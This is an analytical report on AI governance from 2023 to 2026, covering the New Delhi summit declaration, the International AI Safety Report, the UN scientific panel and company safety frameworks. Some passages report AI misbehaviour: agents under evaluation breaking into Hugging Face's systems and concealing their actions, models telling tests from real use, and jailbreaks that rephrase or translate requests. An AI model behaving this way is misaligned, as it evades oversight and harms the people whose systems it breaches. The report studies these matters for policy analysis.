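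The section on secure and trusted AI comes closest to the subject of the earlier summits. Governments consider it important to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects", and they recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The term "security aspects" is broad enough to cover both a stolen password and a biological weapon. Governments do not say how serious the problem is or what would make them act, and the only measures they assign to a particular actor are industry's voluntary ones. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported a cautious tone on dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these.

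Even the Paris statement was more specific than the New Delhi declaration. The Paris signatories promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity, and they noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. In New Delhi, governments mentioned only "existing international and other initiatives". All but two (Nigeria and Turkey) of the 28 countries that had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley endorsed the New Delhi text.

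Press counts of the endorsements range from 86 to 91, partly because some countries joined late. The Indian Embassy in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives an earlier list of 87 countries, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Both this list and the later one also include the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for agriculture.

### Drafts and disputed words

The European Commission sought to join the drafting in mid-January, according to the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). The earliest public draft is the revised version of 10 February. Its security section is identical to the final one, as is the section in the copy that the Council sent to member states on 13 February. After 10 February the organisers only corrected some spelling and grammar and added the list of endorsers. As in Paris, the safety language was already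 thin in the earliest public draft.

The declaration's wording on safety appears to have been stronger earlier in the negotiations. According to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), the Trusted AI Commons began as the "AI Safety Commons" and was renamed during the negotiations. The heading seems to have changed in a similar way. The working group behind the Commons was called "Safe and Trusted AI", according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, while the declaration uses "Secure and Trusted AI". The new names are less specific about the purpose, but the plan for the Commons still covers technical safety resources, including tools for evaluating, attacking and auditing models. DGA Group noted in February that the Commons had not yet launched publicly.

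DGA Group also pointed out that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, is missing from the declaration, and thought that governments had softened some provisions "under external pressure". It did not say who applied the pressure. The United States is an obvious candidate, since it had reportedly opposed similar language in Paris, but no public document confirms this. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from initiatives that it thought duplicated the United Nations' work. Objections like this may explain why governments mostly "take note" of the initiatives without adopting them.

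### "Frontier AI commitments" with a new meaning

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists eleven participants, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The first seven had also signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks.

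Under the first commitment, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies are to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit on how people use their systems. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the aim is to give governments evidence on jobs, skills and productivity.

The second commitment is "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to the official description in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, the aim is to make AI work well across languages, cultures and practical settings. Companies and governments are to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, with "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods.

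| Question | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What problem? | Severe risks from frontier models | Little evidence on AI's economic effects; weak testing in many languages |
| What do companies promise? | Set thresholds and publish a safety framework | Publish usage findings and improve multilingual tests |
| What triggers a response? | A model reaching a threshold | Nothing |
| When must a company stop? | When it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds | Never |
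| By when? | The Paris summit, for the framework | The next summit, for the usage findings |

The declaration and the companies' commitments have similar names and are easily confused. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the companies' commitments as "a pair of safety commitments", although a company could meet the first by publishing usage data, such as how many accountants use its chatbot. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* credited the declaration with an emphasis on usage data and multilingual models, which are in the companies' commitments but not in the declaration.

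Multilingual testing does relate to severe risks. People who want dangerous help can translate a request into a language in which the model has had little safety training, and may get an answer it would refuse to give in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, cites the New Delhi commitments and applies multilingual testing to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. It also describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, in which testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, was consistently the weakest of the five areas tested, especially outside English.

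A company could therefore use its work on the second commitment to find serious weaknesses, but it has not promised to do so. The official description is about how well AI works for "diverse populations". Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* called the commitment a "massive step forward" and a clear, though non-binding, "requirement" to test in several languages. The commitment is new, but "requirement" is too strong a word for a voluntary promise that leaves the methods to the companies.

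The new commitments did not cancel the Seoul ones. However, the summit was an opportunity to ask the eight Seoul signatories without a framework when they would publish one. Perrigo (2026) observed in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the official commitments made "no overt mention" of earlier efforts on risk. The companies are expected to report on their New Delhi promises through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers publicly describe their practices.

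### Why the United States endorsed it

Michael Kratsios, a White House official, led the American delegation. On 20 February, the day before India released the declaration, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He urged governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination.

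Signing the declaration was compatible with most of this because the text creates no duties or supervisory body, and governments promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Kratsios considered some regulatory frameworks necessary but wanted them to be national. His warning about symbolic efforts is harder to reconcile with the signature.

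The declaration also largely omits the subjects that had reportedly troubled the American government in Paris. It does not mention existential risk or the United Nations. Environmental concerns appear in a passage on AI's growing demands for energy and natural resources, which offers efficiency as the answer. The declaration is much closer to the American position than the Paris text was, though the American government had conceded little in the meantime.

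The Trump administration also had commercial reasons to please India, the host. Kratsios used his speech to promote a programme for exporting American AI. On the same day, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, and the two countries promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Dawn reported. Refusing India's declaration a day later would have been awkward.

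The EU described its own endorsement in nearly opposite terms, as a way of "strengthening global AI governance" (European Commission, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*, 2026). Both descriptions were possible because the declaration required so little of either side. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told reporters that the American signature signaled an "AI-industry approved" agenda.

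### The British and Chinese signatures

Britain's signature is hard to reconcile with its objections to the Paris text, which it had found to contain too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text has nothing practical on global governance and is vague on security. If those objections had decided the Paris refusal, Britain should have refused again. Its signature therefore gives some support to observers who attributed that refusal to alignment with Washington, though British officials may simply have thought that a second refusal would achieve nothing.

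China endorsed the declaration but was "all but absent" from the summit, in Perrigo's words. The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, which may fully explain the absence, though India and China are also strategic rivals. The small delegation affected the discussions more than the text. China had sent a vice minister to Bletchley, and its researchers had been willing to discuss loss of control, but few Chinese participants were in New Delhi to continue that conversation.

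### The argument for access and use

India wanted to show that it could lead on AI and attract investment. The Indian conglomerate Reliance announced plans worth $110 billion and its rival Adani announced plans worth $100 billion, and organisers opened the venue to the public for the first days. Perrigo thought the event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country, and its motto was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the motto because it made talk of welfare and human flourishing credible, and she doubted that any Western summit would have chosen it.

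Supporters of India's agenda can still take the dangers seriously. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh et al. present the spread of useful AI and its effects on development as "legitimate organizing principles" for international cooperation, which need not wait until governments settle the questions of safety. Most of the endorsing countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development happens almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so other countries have little leverage over it. Those countries' governments have more influence over whether a model works in their hospitals and languages than over the threshold at which an American company stops training.

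Safety and access also overlap, since multilingual tests can protect people whose languages developers have neglected. According to The Asia Group, fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a "Global South Network for Trustworthy AI" at the summit.

A declaration can cover both subjects, which weakens this case. India had signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which combined innovation and inclusivity with a detailed account of severe risks. An AI-assisted pandemic would also endanger people in countries without a frontier developer, and their governments' lack of leverage is a reason to state their concerns together. Participants also raised the dangers at the summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on stage that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and warned of a global totalitarian regime. DGA Group reported that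 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but were largely absent from public discussions among political and industry leaders.

Governments also promised little on access. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called at the summit for a $3 billion global fund on AI, but the declaration includes no funding. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions on job losses, power infrastructure and the effects on artists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was milder, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and saying the most important thing was that there were any at all.

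### Geneva, the United Nations and other forums

Frontier risk could next return to a summit declaration at Geneva in June 2027, the next scheduled leaders' meeting in the series. The companies' usage findings are due by then. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit.

The United Nations has a separate process, which governments endorsed in the Paris statement but did not mention in New Delhi. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states, and an independent scientific panel provides it with evidence. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (March 2026) argued that the Dialogue should supply the accountability that India's declaration lacked. The panel could help by proposing compatible safety frameworks and benchmarks that would "bind (or at least guide)" national regulators.

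The Dialogue has no power to regulate companies, so guidance is the more realistic hope. Kratsios singled it out in New Delhi for "a general atmosphere of fear". The UN can include countries that have no frontier developers, but it cannot make the US government apply its proposals to the American companies that do much of the frontier work.

Some safety researchers had already begun to turn to forums other than the summits. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, was due to meet in Paris the week after New Delhi with at least 1,000 participants. DGA Group expected more safety work to move to organisations like this one, which welcome Chinese researchers and companies. It also expected Chinese officials to discuss AI model safety at conferences in Singapore and Shanghai later in 2026, without American delegations.

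## The International AI Safety Report: an expert text that governments do not negotiate

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. These dangers are missing from the summit's declaration. Governments asked for the report at Bletchley, nominated people to advise on it and contributed forewords, but they do not negotiate its text.

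### Who writes it and who may comment

The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. The government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives the chair "final decision-making authority" and bars the report from recommending policies. Most of the writers come from universities and research groups, and neither edition lists any of them as a government's nominee.

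Governments comment through an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member for the first edition. Some nominees were academics, but the American nominee worked at the Commerce Department and the Emirati nominee in the prime minister's office. Panel members, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups all see a full draft. For the 2026 edition, the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The writers could therefore decide whether to accept a government's comment, whereas a similar phrase in the summit texts gives governments the discretion.

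Companies have the same limited role. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, which assesses products like theirs. They could argue for milder wording but could not require it.

The UK has more influence over the report than other governments do because it chose the chair and its AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. The writers' independence therefore depends partly on the UK not using that influence. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that the British government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

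The procedure also allows quick changes. The first edition was completed on 5 December 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3. Before publication in January, Bengio added a note warning that progress might remain fast or even accelerate, and that readers should interpret the risk assessments with that in mind. Thirty governments probably could not have negotiated such a note in those few weeks.

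### What the two editions found

The 2025 edition reported experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company had raised its assessment of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". The writers cautioned that real attempts still required substantial expertise and resources, and that much of the relevant research was classified. A year later, several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. It was still difficult to judge how much the need for physical materials would hinder an attacker.

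The evidence on cyberattacks changed more clearly. In 2025, AI systems could handle tasks of low and medium complexity, and state-sponsored groups were exploring how to use them to survey targets. By 2026, criminals and state-associated attackers were using AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Neither edition settled whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

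The International AI Safety Report was more cautious about loss of control. The 2025 edition called it a hypothetical future scenario and reported a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible in that period, and others considered it likely. The 2026 edition also found that existing systems could not pose this risk, but reported progress in relevant abilities such as autonomous operation. It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous capability before release.

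Safeguards had improved by 2026, although users could sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The International AI Safety Report found that several layers of protection work better than one. It also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risks in the real world.

Governments described the dangers of AI more vaguely in New Delhi than they had in Paris, even though the experts' findings on misuse had become more serious between the two editions of the report.

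### The same months in expert and government language

The table pairs short phrases from each edition with phrases from the declaration that followed it.

| Subject | Expert report | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| A named danger, early 2025 | AI can "provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons" | Paris: "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
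| Security, February 2026 | Attackers "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations" | New Delhi: "the potential security aspects" |
| Protection, February 2026 | Technical safeguards "still show significant limitations" | New Delhi: "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The second pair is the closest match because both texts are about security and date from the same month. Governments used the word "potential" for a subject where the experts had documented actual attacks.

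In the first pair, the Paris signatories chose among hazards that the 2025 edition covered. They kept the manipulation of public opinion, which overlaps with information integrity, and left out weapons and cyberattacks. The strength of the evidence does not explain this choice, because the 2025 edition found limited evidence of how common or effective such manipulation was.

In the third pair, governments and experts agreed that most measures were voluntary, but the experts also reported gaps in existing safeguards and said that a few jurisdictions were turning some risk management practices into law.

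### How fair the comparison is

The International AI Safety Report contains no commitments, so only two of the six questions used to compare summit texts apply to it, those about the hazard and its gravity. A declaration could discuss biological weapons much more vaguely than the report does and still be more useful as a commitment.

The report's scope also sharpens the contrast. It concentrates on risks, and the 2026 edition narrows the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. A declaration that also covers jobs, health and energy will naturally have less room for weapons, so the difference in length means little.

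Political texts can also describe dangers plainly, as the Seoul ministers' statement did in 2024, just after the report's interim edition appeared. But plain description has greater consequences for a minister than for a scientist, because a declaration implies action.

The forewords to the report show how some of the same governments wrote when they did not have to negotiate. In the 2025 edition, France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, jointly wrote that "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety". The Paris summit, where the organisers kept the report out of the main programme, opened a few weeks later. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and pointed to "dangerous capability thresholds". The declaration that India released later that month contains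 neither "safety" nor "threshold".

Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the Indian text, given Vaishnaw's foreword. Unlike that text, a foreword needs no other government's consent and creates no expectation of a new policy. Either difference could explain why the foreword's language is plainer.

### Which governments backed each edition

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the 2025 edition and 29 for the 2026 edition, according to the abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. China is on both lists, and the only difference between them is that the United States is missing from the second.

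Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back the 2026 edition, though it had given feedback on earlier versions. It is unclear whether the US objected to the content or was withdrawing from another international project. Later that month, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

The American withdrawal did not stop publication, because the report does not need any government's approval. The backing of the other 29 governments is also weaker than a signature, because both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A minister can therefore nominate a panel member and still reject the findings.

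### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, gives governments a much larger role than the AI report does. Scientists write the long chapters of an IPCC report, and delegates from member governments then discuss and approve its Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence. The UK government took inspiration from the IPCC when it drew up the AI report's principles, but it did not copy this approval process.

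At a particularly difficult approval session in Berlin in April 2014, delegations from about 195 countries had five days to agree on a 33-page summary of more than 2,000 pages about limiting climate change. The economist Robert Stavins took part and was jointly responsible for the section on international cooperation. He published his letter of complaint to the working group's leaders in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014).

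The authors had spent months revising the section in response to governments' comments, and sent delegates a new draft on 7 April. The full meeting reached it at about 10 p.m. on 11 April. Delegates would not go through the text there, so the chairs gave a smaller group two hours to find acceptable wording. That group removed almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. The full meeting approved the rest at about 3 a.m.

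Under IPCC rules, an objection from one country can hold up the whole summary, and in several cases one or two countries got a sentence or an example removed. Many members of the small group also negotiated for their countries in the UN climate talks, so they were approving an assessment of research on their own work. Stavins blamed the rules and this conflict of interest, not the individual delegates. In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he explained that governments had cut passages that conflicted with their negotiating positions but had not disputed the science.

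This is one author's account of his own section, and the figures vary. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that the section shrank by 66%. By either figure, the section lost most of its text, but the case was unusual. Mach, Freeman and colleagues found that government review and approval generally made IPCC summaries longer. The delegates in Berlin also had no power over the underlying chapters, which still contained everything the delegates had cut from the summary.

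Defenders of approval argue that it makes governments share responsibility for the findings. A delegation that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some academics. Mach and colleagues say approval gives scientists and governments "joint ownership" of current knowledge. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, regard government endorsement as a key element of the IPCC's perceived success.

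The AI report loses most of this benefit. Its panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to a UK government notice, but no minister has approved any of the text. But an IPCC-style rule would have given every participating government, including the US in early 2026, a veto over the wording. Bengio would then have had to choose between a weaker text and no approved text.

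IPCC delegates start from a draft by the report's authors and discuss each sentence with them at the approval meeting, whereas a summit declaration does not start from the AI report. The Berlin delegates had to delete Stavins's text from a draft, which left a record of the cuts, but officials in Paris and New Delhi could omit the AI report's findings without deleting anything.

### The United Nations panel

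The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise for a planned UN panel on AI. An advisory council could amend the scientists' report if two-thirds of its members approved each change, and would also approve the final version. The aim was to encourage political support without letting one country block the text.

The UN instead gave governments control over who sits on its scientific panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends a list of members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their reports should be relevant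 to policy but "non-prescriptive", and may not cover military AI.

In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that more than 2,600 people had applied to join the panel. The United States requested a recorded vote on the final list, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN account of the meeting. Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Britain voiced a milder concern, urging the members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreements and to publish them.

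The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members' terms began on 12 February 2026, published its first assessment on 1 July, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio, who chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, went further in the press release, saying that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments had used the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley but dropped it at Seoul. Because Bengio leads both this panel and the International AI Safety Report, their warnings are not entirely independent.

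The panel's first thematic brief concerned an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), issued on 21 September, summarises the brief. Bengio explained that researchers had long associated loss of control with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

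The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. Seven months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had found that existing systems lacked the capabilities for the most serious scenarios, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. The incident does not contradict that finding, because people stopped it, but it makes the New Delhi phrase "potential security aspects" seem outdated.

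A second brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists under 20 November, is closer to the concerns of the New Delhi summit. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. It also found that systems often perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of these languages. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", but there is no evidence that this request determined the brief's subject.

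Governments do not review or approve the panel's findings. They negotiate in the Global Dialogue, whose co-chairs will seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance at the May 2027 meeting in New York. The panel's next annual report is due for the same meeting. Governments keep some power over the panel's future, since the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's mandate when it reviews the UN's digital agreements in the session that begins in September 2027.

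## Company safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

Several AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks since the Seoul summit, and the changes mostly did not follow those in the governments' declarations. Companies added hazards that governments had stopped mentioning, and Anthropic began publishing regular reports on its models' risks. But the leading companies also attached more conditions to their promises to stop, mainly because of what their competitors might do.

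### The first three frameworks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons required stricter filters and better protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when capabilities outrun safety procedures. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 kept the main elements of the first version.

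Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if every score was medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if no score remained critical.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. It set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. If a model came close to one of these levels, the company would plan how to secure the weights and limit what users could do with the model.

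Later that year, METR found that all three frameworks covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that replicate themselves or automate AI research. Ministers at Seoul described many of the same severe risks, but the companies had written about them first.

### New hazards and softer thresholds

The table sets the main versions against the nearest summit.

| Date | Framework | Timing | Main change |
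|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, 1.0 | Six weeks before Bletchley | First framework, with a commitment to pause |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Six weeks after Bletchley | Four hazards, each with four risk levels |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Four days before Seoul | Critical capability levels |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, 2.0 | Five months after Seoul | AI research added; self-replication threshold softened |
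| February 2025 | Meta, first version; Google DeepMind, second; xAI, draft | Around the Paris deadline | Two new frameworks and one revision |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Two months after Paris | Self-improvement added, persuasion dropped, clause on rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, 2.2 | Three months after Paris | Narrower security standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Seven months after Paris | Manipulation and resistance to shutdown added |
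| February 2026 | Anthropic, 3.0 | Four days after New Delhi | Unilateral pause removed; risk reports added |

The ministers' wording had little effect on the details of the second version of Anthropic's scaling policy. At Seoul, ministers had named models that replicate or adapt without human approval as a severe risk. Under the policy's first version, a model with this ability would have triggered stricter safeguards. Five months after the summit, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which triggers only further testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the abilities the company had first considered would not make the stricter safeguards necessary. The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, a danger the ministers had not mentioned. It also raised the maximum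 interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. Two months after governments promised in Paris to keep addressing risks to information integrity, OpenAI removed persuasion from the hazards its framework tracks and left it to its usage rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice, published that July, is a likelier reason for the addition than the Paris promise, although the company had also done its own research on the subject. Zhang and colleagues list four risks in the code, including "harmful manipulation".

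Meta's first framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's critical threshold. To reach it, a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model may fall below the threshold if a competitor's model already offers the same help.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains numerical thresholds, which are rare. One condition for release is that a model lies less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure state things they do not believe. Anybody with the test can check this result, but a model that lies 45% of the time would pass. This is a very low bar for a safeguard against loss of control.

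Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, separately from the summits. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework for other developers, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. It covers loss of control as well as biological and cyber threats. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results.

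### Clauses about competitors

A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and influence without making the world much safer. By April 2025 all three leading developers had written this concern into their frameworks.

Anthropic's commitment to pause was never quite unconditional. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

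OpenAI's clause of April 2025 lets it reduce its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. For instance, if a rival's model gives out instructions for a weapon, OpenAI's refusal to do so protects fewer people. Before reducing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that this does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

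### Anthropic removes the unilateral pause

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its old system with version 3.0. For each capability threshold, the new policy has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and another that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

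The two lists differ most on AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to research better security, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish reports. These measures are substantial, but they do not require Anthropic to stop if the argument for safety fails.

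Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in testing. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

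The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that governments and other developers would act together when its thresholds were reached. It wrote that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

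The policy's more general argument is that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on leading models. Semafor relayed an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

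Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

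The first promise will rarely apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise requires evidence about rivals' private precautions that Anthropic may not be able to get. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor's precautions are weak or unknown.

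### The dispute over broken promises

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some concluded no company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic said in its announcement that the policy "was always planned to be a living document", and argued that it was being open about the problem before its models reached the higher levels.

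The timing makes this defence less convincing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It replaced the rules two weeks later. The company had also narrowed a security standard the year before, just as it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third level of security had to stop, and it put that level into effect for the first time the same month. Its explanation was plausible: few employees could steal a model, and the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards.

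Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so the rewrite did not breach the framework. The rewrite is harder to reconcile with the company's promise at Seoul to stop if safeguards fell short. Anthropic published its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires for a change of approach. But if publishing reasons is enough, a signatory can abandon even the promise to stop, the strongest in the commitments, by explaining why.

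Smaller lapses are easier to establish because Anthropic reported them itself. Outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

### What became stricter

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must explain in the report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must acknowledge significant risks even if other developers' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that others already create, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which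 has a formal role in overseeing the company.

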